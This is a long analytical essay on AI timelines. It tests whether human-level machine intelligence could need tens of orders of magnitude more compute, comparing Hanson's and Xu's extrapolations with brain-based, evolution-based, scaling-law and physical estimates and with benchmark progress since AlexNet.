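Hanson does not say how wide the curve is, but its width strongly affects both the pace of automation and the computing power HLMI needs. About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the middle. If the standard deviation is ten orders of magnitude, computers that improve at Xu's rates would take about 140 years to automate the middle two-thirds of jobs, or half a percent of all jobs a year. If it is one order of magnitude, they would take 14 years. HLMI has to do every job, including the most demanding. The most demanding job in a thousand is about three standard deviations above the middle, so it needs 31 orders of magnitude more computing power than the typical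 job if the standard deviation is ten orders, and three if it is one. With a wide curve, then, HLMI could need tens of orders of magnitude more computing power than typical jobs do, and the steady pace of automation so far would be consistent with that.

Hanson's only argument for the lognormal shape, besides the steady rate itself, is that many things are distributed lognormally. He allows that jobs may clump at certain levels, which would produce bursts and lulls. One commenter on *Lognormal Jobs* expected a clump among the most difficult jobs. If harder work is usually more valuable, employers have a reason to make jobs more demanding, up to the limit of what people can do. Many jobs would then need nearly as much computing power as a human brain has. Computers would displace few workers until they reached that level, and a great many soon afterwards.

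Someone replied that real jobs vary widely in the ability they require, and that most are much easier than the feats of perception and movement that animals perform in nature. Work that requires more ability than humans have doesn't get done, but it isn't clear why so many jobs should be right at that limit. The reply is plausible for single tasks, but a job combines many of them. A receptionist whose work is mostly simple may also have to calm down an angry visitor. If nearly every job includes one or two tasks close to the limit of human ability, most jobs will require close to that much ability, even though the difficulty of individual tasks varies widely.

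The reply also creates a problem for the compute claim. If work that is too hard for people does not get done, human ability sets an upper limit on the whole distribution. People do every existing job with a human brain, so no job needs more computing power than a brain has, provided that computers use theirs as efficiently. The requirements can spread over many orders of magnitude below that limit, which may well explain why automation has been gradual, but they cannot spread far above it. So the model can support "several tens" only if today's computers are tens of orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, or if AI uses computing power vastly less efficiently than brains do. The model also concerns the computing power needed to do a job, whereas Xu's 10^76 FLOP is for training a system that can do it.

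### Twenty doublings

Xu found a passage in the blog post defending *The Age of Em* where Hanson seems to measure the distance to human-level AI in economic growth instead of years. Hanson wrote that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If brain emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An economy run by emulations might double every month, in which case the second half of the work would take ten months instead of 150 years. Xu takes this to mean that Hanson's forecast is about inputs, and that human-level AI needs the input growth of the past twenty years many times over.

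Xu is right that Hanson evidently doesn't think AI research needs a fixed number of years. But twenty doublings multiply the economy by only about a million, or six orders of magnitude, while Xu's rates produce 43 orders of magnitude more compute in three centuries. To make up the difference, compute would have to keep outgrowing the economy as it did in the past, and Hanson expected hardware's growth advantage to shrink. He also treats doublings as a stand-in for innovation of every kind, since the economy grows mainly because people get better at what they do. Growth from making more emulations doesn't bring AI any closer, and if half of the growth comes from that, the ten remaining steps take twenty doublings. He therefore requires much more innovation across the whole economy. Better hardware is part of that, but the passage doesn't show how large a part.

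### If emulations come first

Hanson's estimate of centuries applies only to what he calls the usual kind of AI, which people build by writing algorithms, including statistical ones that learn from data. He expected brain emulations much sooner, within roughly a century. To make one, an engineer would scan a particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer, without having to understand how the person thinks.

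The definition of HLMI also covers brain emulations. If a computer runs a copy of an electrician's mind, controls a robot body and wires a house better and for less money than the electrician, it is an unaided machine that outperforms a human worker. It needs enough compute to run a brain, but it doesn't need a training run like GPT-3's, because the electrician has already learned the trade. A century of growth at Xu's rates would add 14 orders of magnitude, and an emulation might not need all of them. Hanson can therefore expect HLMI with far less compute than Daniel_Eth's comment implies. The comment can describe Hanson's view only if it is limited to AI that doesn't copy a brain.

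Emulations would also bring non-emulation AI sooner in calendar time, because they would speed up the whole economy. Hanson doubted that they would speed up AI research much more than anything else. Researchers could inspect emulated brains and experiment on them, but he compared this to reading another programmer's tangled code and thought it would less than double the pace of AI research relative to the rest of the economy. *AGI Timelines* finds a larger effect plausible, since emulations could be more intelligent than today's researchers and run faster. It gives Hanson about a 15 percent chance of being basically right about the timing of non-emulation AI, even granting his assumptions about emulations.

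### His later forecasts

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. The piece is undated, but it mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems in the news, so it is probably from around 2022. At Xu's rates, the largest training run would grow by about 19 orders of magnitude from 2021 to 2150, reaching around 10^42 FLOP. This is enormous, but far below 10^76. Hanson's date also covers emulations, which he thought "a bit more likely" to reach human level first than AI based on language models, so his median for AI based on language models alone may be later.

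His reasons had changed too. He recalled that impressive demonstrations had persuaded him to leave physics for AI in 1983, and that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He concluded that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is a fair warning to anyone who expects human-level AI soon, but it applies equally to an expert who says that a field has come 5 percent of the way.

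He now looked at how income is divided instead of asking experts. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share had always been very low and was rising very slowly. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu agreed that this kind of extrapolation gives a timeline of centuries, but they rejected it. If jobs do clump near the limit of human ability, AI's share of income would stay small and then rise very fast, so a small share is weak evidence that AI has far to go.

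Hanson has also given the date in other ways. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a blog post in which he predicts that, if past trends continue, AI will dominate the economy at some point in the next few centuries, perhaps as emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms". The outline of his interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *From Poetry to Programming*, lists "a several century innovation pause" and, two minutes later, full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. It is unclear from the headings whether the 60 to 90 years are a forecast or the time AI has left before the pause begins. At Xu's rates, 60 to 90 years would add between 9 and 13 orders of magnitude.

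## Estimates from brains, evolution and physics

Xu's figure of 10^76 FLOP depends on experts' judgments of progress in their own fields. Other estimates of the compute requirement don't rely on such judgments. One starts from the speed of the human brain, which already does every task that HLMI has to do. Others start from the evolution that produced the brain, the rate at which language models improve as they grow, and the energy that reaches Earth.

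### Brain speed times a childhood

The simplest estimate multiplies the brain's speed, in FLOP per second, by the number of seconds a person spends learning. Thirty years of childhood and education last about 10^9 seconds, so the total number of FLOP is about 10^9 times the number the brain performs each second.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain after consulting more than 30 experts, including Hanson. He mainly works out how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's cells well enough to match the brain's performance. The brain has very roughly 10^15 synapses (connections between nerve cells), and each passes on a signal about once a second. At one FLOP per signal, that makes 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible,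 depending on how much the model has to include. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

A separate energy argument supports the upper end. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith does not consider this kind of argument airtight, but he thinks the compute requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit.

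Carlsmith's plausible range comes to 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over thirty years. The forum post *On AI and Compute* (2019) does a similar calculation with 10^16 operations per second and 18 years, which gives about 10^25 operations. At the same speed, 300 years gives about 10^26. A person would need roughly that long to play as many games of Go as the program AlphaGo Zero played in training. The author expected human-level AI to need an amount between these two totals.

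That estimate now looks too low, at least for today's methods. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does in thirty years, and it could not do most of what an educated adult can. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. This figure depends on their assumption that a model trained with 10^29 FLOP would be about as capable as a person, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

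The calculation leaves out whatever evolution has built into people's brains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that this inheritance is small because the genome contains only billions of bits. But a few billion bits can describe a very good learning method, and evolution may have needed far more computation to find that method than a brain needs to use it.

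### If neurons do much more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain runs at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, a hundred thousand to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. About three of the extra orders of magnitude come from the complexity of single neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to predict the output of one biological neuron. The other two come from how often neurons compute. A neuron that fires once a second could have fired about a hundred times in that second, and it processes its inputs the whole time.

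At these speeds, thirty years of learning take about 10^30 FLOP. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use an estimate by the chip company Cerebras, which implies that training a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the brain has synapses would take 8 × 10^26 FLOP. They multiply this by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons, by 10,000 for the data a person takes in, and by ten for an optimistic assumption about how much of the calculation the hardware could skip. The result is about 8 × 10^34, so their full range is 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP.

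The adjustment for complexity may be too large. A network that predicts every voltage in a pocket calculator would need far more arithmetic than the calculator does, and much of a neuron's electrical behaviour may likewise have little to do with thinking. The range also comes from people who are unlikely to understate the difficulty, since they give AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost a 0.4 percent chance of arriving by 2043. Yet even the top of their range is only 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

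Much of their pessimism comes from the cost of running the AI. On 2023 hardware, a system that needs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, and their limit is $25 an hour. The definition of HLMI also includes a price condition, so a system could be too expensive to run even if training it was affordable. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, the same hardware would cost about $2.50 an hour.

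### Copying a brain in more detail

A brain emulation needs no training run, only a computer fast enough to run it. The speed required depends on how much detail the emulation has to include.

If a simple model of neurons and synapses is enough, Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second should be sufficient. If each neuron needs something like Beniaguev's network, the requirement is closer to 10^21 FLOP per second. The most detailed emulation would simulate every atom. A brain of about 1.4 kilograms contains around 10^26 atoms. Simulations at this level advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so they take 10^15 steps for each second of brain activity. At 100 FLOP per atom per step, the emulation needs 10^43 FLOP per second. It would use about 10^48 FLOP to simulate a day of thought, and 10^52 to simulate thirty years from birth instead of copying an adult.

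Brain emulation can support an estimate of "several tens" of orders of magnitude only at a level of detail that is very unlikely to be necessary. Molecules in a warm brain constantly jostle at random, and people's memories and skills survive it. An atomic simulation would use nearly all its compute to model this jostling.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, combined several of these ideas in a 2020 report to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require with 2020 methods. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI summarises her six "biological anchors" as different interpretations of what it took to "train" the human brain.

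The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. Multiplying the brain's estimated computation per second by that time gives about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was higher, about 10^28 FLOP, to allow for human designs often being less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the anchor only 5 percent of the weight.

She relied most on three neural network anchors. These assume a model that runs at about the speed of the brain but learns as inefficiently as artificial networks do:

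training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the size of the model. Cotra called the seconds per example the horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before its performance can be judged. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be a year for running a business. With short horizons, her median was about 10^31 FLOP. A year contains 3 × 10^7 seconds, so very long horizons raise the requirement to around 10^38 FLOP.

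Another anchor uses the size of the genome to estimate how many parameters the model needs. The largest is the evolution anchor, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe as an estimate of the computation that all animals did over evolutionary history. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons. If 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time and each does 10^4 FLOP per second, together they do 10^25 FLOP per second. A billion years contain about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

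Cotra gave 90 percent of the weight to the six anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She therefore thought it unlikely but not absurd that transformative AI would need more computation than evolution did.

### What rerunning evolution leaves out

The evolution anchor matters most for Xu's argument, since he rejects 10^76 on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence with far less compute. Rerunning evolution would not require people to understand intelligence, but it would take more than the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. That figure counts only the computation in the animals' nervous systems, and a rerun would also have to simulate their environment.

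Simulating a simple environment would not add much to the total. Using as much compute for the environment as for the nervous systems would only double it, and would provide about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10 m by 10 m patch of the Earth's surface. A good graphics card can do about that much, so the environment could be fairly detailed. But if each worm needed its own simulated surroundings, at 10^11 FLOP per second, the total would rise to about 10^48 FLOP. It is unclear how much detail evolution needs. A simulation could also use fewer worms, or select directly for intelligence, which natural selection favoured only when it happened to help an animal reproduce.

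Luck is harder to account for. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if it fails to evolve on nearly all others. If only one in a billion planets with animals produces something like a human, people might have to rerun evolution a billion times, which would raise the compute estimate from 10^41 to 10^50. If the odds were even lower, the estimate would rise further, with no obvious limit.

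Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to this in a 2012 paper on evolutionary arguments for AI. They pointed to animals such as octopuses and crows, which learn and solve problems well although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. The selection effect can't explain this, because we would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. Much of what intelligence requires apparently evolved more than once. This does not show that the final step to human ability was easy, or that nervous systems were likely to appear. How much luck to allow for also depends on how one should reason from the fact that we exist. On some theories, that fact is itself evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

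### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI theorist, rejected the whole method. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he distrusted the anchors and also expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, it would be odd to say that people could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900 because they had learned to use engines more efficiently. Alexander notes that no comparable break has happened in AI since 2020, and that progress has continued to follow effective compute.

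Even if Yudkowsky is right, his objection doesn't support the claim that HLMI needs several tens of orders of magnitude more compute. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought researchers would look for a faster approach if the current one turned out to be slow. His objection is a good reason not to treat the brain's speed as a minimum, but a weaker reason to reject the evolution anchor as a maximum, since evolution has already worked once.

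### How Cotra's forecast has held up

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Alexander thinks the original forecast is no longer plausible, although most of her assumptions were good. She was close on spending and the price of computation. But she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms became about three times as efficient every year, rather than 30 percent more efficient as she had assumed.

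Her estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed progress toward transformative AI would be slower, and admitted she had spent less time on this input than on any other. A later version of the model gave 2030 when John Crox put in the measured growth rates.

Cotra's model would have given a worse date with inputs from a forecasting tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into the model and got a date of around 2090. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and to reach only $35 million in 2024. Epoch AI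 estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million. The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress was faster than Cotra's but still too slow.

None of them forecast the compute requirement itself, and Cotra's errors were about how quickly people would reach it. But progress since 2020 is evidence against the lowest values. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP bring effective compute to around 10^29. That exceeds Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, and HLMI has not arrived.

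### Extrapolating from language models

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" avoids biology. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and E is the part of that error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. As L approaches E, the model's writing becomes harder to distinguish from a person's.

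Epoch AI asked its staff how much text a human judge should have to read to reliably spot a machine that is good enough at a task like scientific research. Their 80 percent range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000, or roughly four scientific papers. They also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, who would therefore need about 400 tokens.

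The formula converts this into FLOP. If "reliably" means odds of nine to one, the ideal judge must collect ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. Each token provides L − E units, the model's avoidable error, which must therefore be about 2.2/400, or 0.0055. The model that achieves this with the least compute has about 10^15 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^18 tokens, far more text than the public internet contains. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 10^34 FLOP in total.

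The estimate depends heavily on the guess about the judge. Requiring ten times as much text adds six and a half orders of magnitude, so the staff's range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens alone gives estimates from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, because automating reasoning may take less compute than imitating human writing so closely. To allow for this, it shrinks the distance from 10^25 FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10^34 into about 10^31.

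HLMI also has to do physical work, so it could need more compute. But physical work would have to add an enormous amount to close the gap between 10^34 and "several tens" of orders of magnitude.

### All the sunlight that has reached Earth

Physics limits how much computation anyone could supply. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, which adds up to 2.5 × 10^34 joules over 4.5 billion years. That is enough energy for at most roughly 10^55 erasures. A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases many bits, so the number of FLOP would be lower. The Nvidia system that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so it could do about 3 × 10^46 FLOP with that much energy.

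Even at one erased bit per FLOP, 10^76 FLOP would take more than 200 billion times the energy the Sun emits in its lifetime. Moving off the Earth and collecting all of the Sun's light would add nine orders of magnitude to the 10^55, and running the computer close to absolute zero would add about two more, bringing the total to only 10^66.

Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer performs only steps that it can undo, and it clears its intermediate results by running those steps backwards instead of erasing them. In principle, it can use arbitrarily little energy per operation if it runs slowly enough. It would need extra memory and steps, and it would still have to erase bits when correcting errors. Cotra mentions reversible computing among the technologies that might make computation cheaper in the long run, but no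 one has built a large reversible computer.

The sunlight calculation is not an estimate of the compute HLMI needs. Although evolution ran on this energy, simulating it could take more than 10^55 operations, because simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the number of bits the process erases. For example, the atomic simulation of a brain needs 10^43 FLOP per second, while the brain itself erases at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

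### Which estimates reach "several tens"

The table below shows how far each estimate is from the training compute of GPT-3 (10^23 FLOP) and of the largest training run with a public estimate (10^27 FLOP to the nearest order of magnitude).

| Estimate | FLOP | Orders of magnitude from GPT-3 | From the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years at 10^13–10^17 FLOP per second | 10^22–10^26 | −1 to 3 | −5 to −1 |
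| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5 | 1 |
| Brain with more complex neurons | 10^30–10^35 | 7 to 12 | 3 to 8 |
| Scaling law, middle values | 10^31–10^34 | 8 to 11 | 4 to 7 |
| Cotra's neural network anchors | 10^31–10^38 | 8 to 15 | 4 to 11 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 18 | 14 |
| Evolution with surroundings for each worm | 10^48 | 25 | 21 |
| Atomic brain emulation, a day to thirty years | 10^48–10^52 | 25 to 29 | 21 to 25 |
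| Sunlight limit (bit erasures) | 10^55 | 32 | 28 |
| Xu's extrapolation | 10^76 | 53 | 49 |

Every estimate for a machine that learns from data is at most 15 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Rerunning evolution takes 18, and it gets into the twenties or beyond only with a very detailed environment or a large allowance for luck. To get close to 10^76 without luck, one would have to simulate every atom in every living thing for a billion years, which takes about 10^75 FLOP. (Living things weigh a few times 10^15 kilograms, and the cost per atom is the same as for the brain.)

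The high estimates also describe how much compute particular methods would use, but HLMI needs only as much as the most efficient method that works. Anyone who thinks it needs "several tens" of orders of magnitude more compute therefore has to explain why every method that uses less would fail. If evolution was lucky to produce intelligence, repeating the process could take that much compute, but this matters only if nobody finds a more efficient way to build intelligence.

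## What real AI systems have achieved with the compute used so far

Hanson started asking experts his question in 2012, the year a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition competition. Deep learning soon spread through the field, and the largest training runs now use about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet did. If Hanson's experts were right about the pace of progress, and progress depends on compute as Xu assumed, this growth should have taken AI another 15 to 30 percent of the way to human-level ability.

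### Nine orders of magnitude

AlexNet took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes that the cards ran at a third of their top speed, which gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, possibly off by a factor of two. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025.

The last column of the table applies the experts' rate, 5 to 10 percent of the distance for every thousandfold increase in compute.

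| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above AlexNet | Predicted progress since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 10^23 | 5.3 | 9–18% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 5.8 | 10–19% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 7.6 | 13–25% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 9 | 15–30% |

Other counts differ slightly. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* gives eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, and Erdil and Besiroglu spoke of nine or ten by 2025. Eight to ten orders would mean 13 to 33 percent.

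The thousandfold step itself seems about right. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months before 2010, which is a factor of about 2,500 over twenty years. After 2010 it doubled roughly every six months.

Hanson extrapolated in years. At his experts' pace, fourteen years would cover only 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance, less than a quarter of what the same answers imply when we count compute, as Xu does. That leaves two predictions to test, and Xu's implies faster progress.

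In September 2026, Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list of models by estimated training compute, with no higher estimate for any closed model released that year. Larger runs have probably taken place, since training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would use several times 10^27 FLOP. That is less than one order of magnitude more than Grok 4 used, and it would add at most three percentage points to the prediction.

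Errors in the estimates hardly matter either. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error bands for Epoch AI's figures, ranging from a factor of 3 for confident estimates to a factor of 31 for speculative ones. Even a factor of 31 changes the prediction by no more than five points. A bigger problem is that Epoch AI infers the compute of some models, such as Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores, so comparing their compute with their scores would be circular. The figures for AlexNet and Grok 3 don't have this problem because they come from the hardware and the training time. Grok 3 took nearly as much compute as Grok 4.

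### The largest run and the rest of the field

Hanson's experts described whole fields, and a field has more compute available than its largest training run uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The share for final runs was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often.

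A company's total computing capacity and the compute it uses to train a model can also grow at very different rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took only about three times as much compute to train as GPT-4, and GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each generation.

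The whole field's compute use in 2012 is harder to estimate. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, so it must have been a tiny part of the total, and the total has therefore grown by less than a factor of a billion. Suppose AI researchers in 2012 did ten thousand times as much computation in a year as AlexNet needed, or 5 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running at a third of their top speed, would do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, so the world total would be around 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, seven and a half orders of magnitude more than in 2012. Much of this compute serves customers, so the compute used for research has grown by perhaps seven orders of magnitude, which gives a prediction of 12 to 23 percent. The 2012 figure is a guess, but making it ten times larger or smaller changes the prediction by only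 two to three percentage points.

### From seconds to hours

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to how long the tasks take humans. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

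Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained that it could not do. The January 2026 version of the test had twice as many long tasks as the one before, but only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The results have also become more sensitive to how METR analyses them. In March 2026, correcting a mistake in METR's statistical model cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion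 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with this set of tasks.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a different mix of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, as in the earlier results, where the time horizon doubled every four months.

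### How much of the distance is twelve hours?

To compare these results with the experts' percentages, we need to place human level on the same scale. Suppose an AI reaches it when it can complete a project that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Twelve hours is 0.6 percent of that. The share is much larger if we count multiplications, as Xu did with his growing dollar. Going from 30 seconds to 2,000 hours takes a factor of 240,000, and AI has already gained a factor of 1,440, which is 59 percent of the way on a logarithmic scale.

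The predicted 15 to 30 percent lies between these two numbers. METR's confidence interval is wide, but it matters much less than the choice of scale. Using either end of the interval, 5 or 66 hours, instead of 12 hours changes the logarithmic answer only to 52 or 72 percent.

Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range.

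It is also unclear how much of the gain came from larger training runs. GPT-5's time horizon was about 45 times as long as GPT-4's, but GPT-5 took at most three times as much compute to train. Better methods must have contributed a lot, as must the extra computation newer models do while answering. By contrast, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in methods.

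### Failures on longer and messier work

A system that succeeds half the time is of limited use as a worker. Time horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter, and METR's figure for the Mythos preview was about three hours. If such a system kept making fatal mistakes at the same rate throughout a 40-hour job, it would finish correctly about 5 percent of the time. It might correct some of its mistakes, but a person would still have to check the result.

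In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A computer can score every one of them. None requires working with other people or AI agents, and few have tight resource limits or heavy penalties for mistakes. But an employee often has to find out what the client wants, wait for a colleague, and avoid deleting the only copy of a database.

Records from inside AI companies support this objection. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real research work than METR's results suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published enough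 detail. Five months is also a short period for judging a trend.

METR's newest tests include work that depends on judgment, and AI did badly on it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved their models' coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, and Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example.

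METR also tried to measure progress on a real research problem with easily checked results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain in speed costs people about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. At best, the models were cheaper than people only on budgets up to $3,300. The test was hard because volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and newer models may do better.

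### Physical work and whole jobs

These tests all take place on computers, but HLMI also has to do physical work, and much less compute has gone into that. Between 2009 and 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found so few milestone systems in robotics and driving that they grouped them with speech, drawing and several other areas. The largest training run in that group used 7 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the largest run in language. The slow progress in robotics is therefore what we'd expect if progress depends on compute, and we can't infer from it how robots would perform after a training run the size of Grok 4's.

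AI has also automated only a very small part of the economy, as Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out in April 2025. They think many people underestimate how much a job involves. Travel agents book flights, but booking takes up little of their working time, so an AI that books flights perfectly replaces very few travel agents. The number of automated jobs is therefore a poor measure of how far AI has progressed, because an AI could learn nine-tenths of the tasks in every job without fully automating any job.

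They gave another example of an ability that doesn't carry over into action. Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

### One capability per thousandfold increase

In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu count three major capabilities that AI has gained since AlexNet. Programs mastered complex games such as Go, language models learned to write and converse, and later models learned abstract reasoning, including coding and mathematics. Compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over that period, so AI gained about one capability for every three orders. They suggest that AI may still need to stay coherent over long periods, act independently, and understand images and sound as fully as people do.

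If those three are all that's missing for remote work, and each takes another three orders of magnitude, AI is about halfway there and needs nine more orders of magnitude, to around 5 × 10^35 FLOP. Hanson's percentages instead imply 10 to 20 steps in total, each a thousandfold increase in compute. One came before 2012 and three since, which leaves 6 to 16 steps, or 18 to 48 orders of magnitude. Anyone who believes the "several tens" figure on these grounds must therefore think that AI lacks roughly 6 to 16 more capabilities as important as language. Physical skills could account for a few, but it is hard to name that many.

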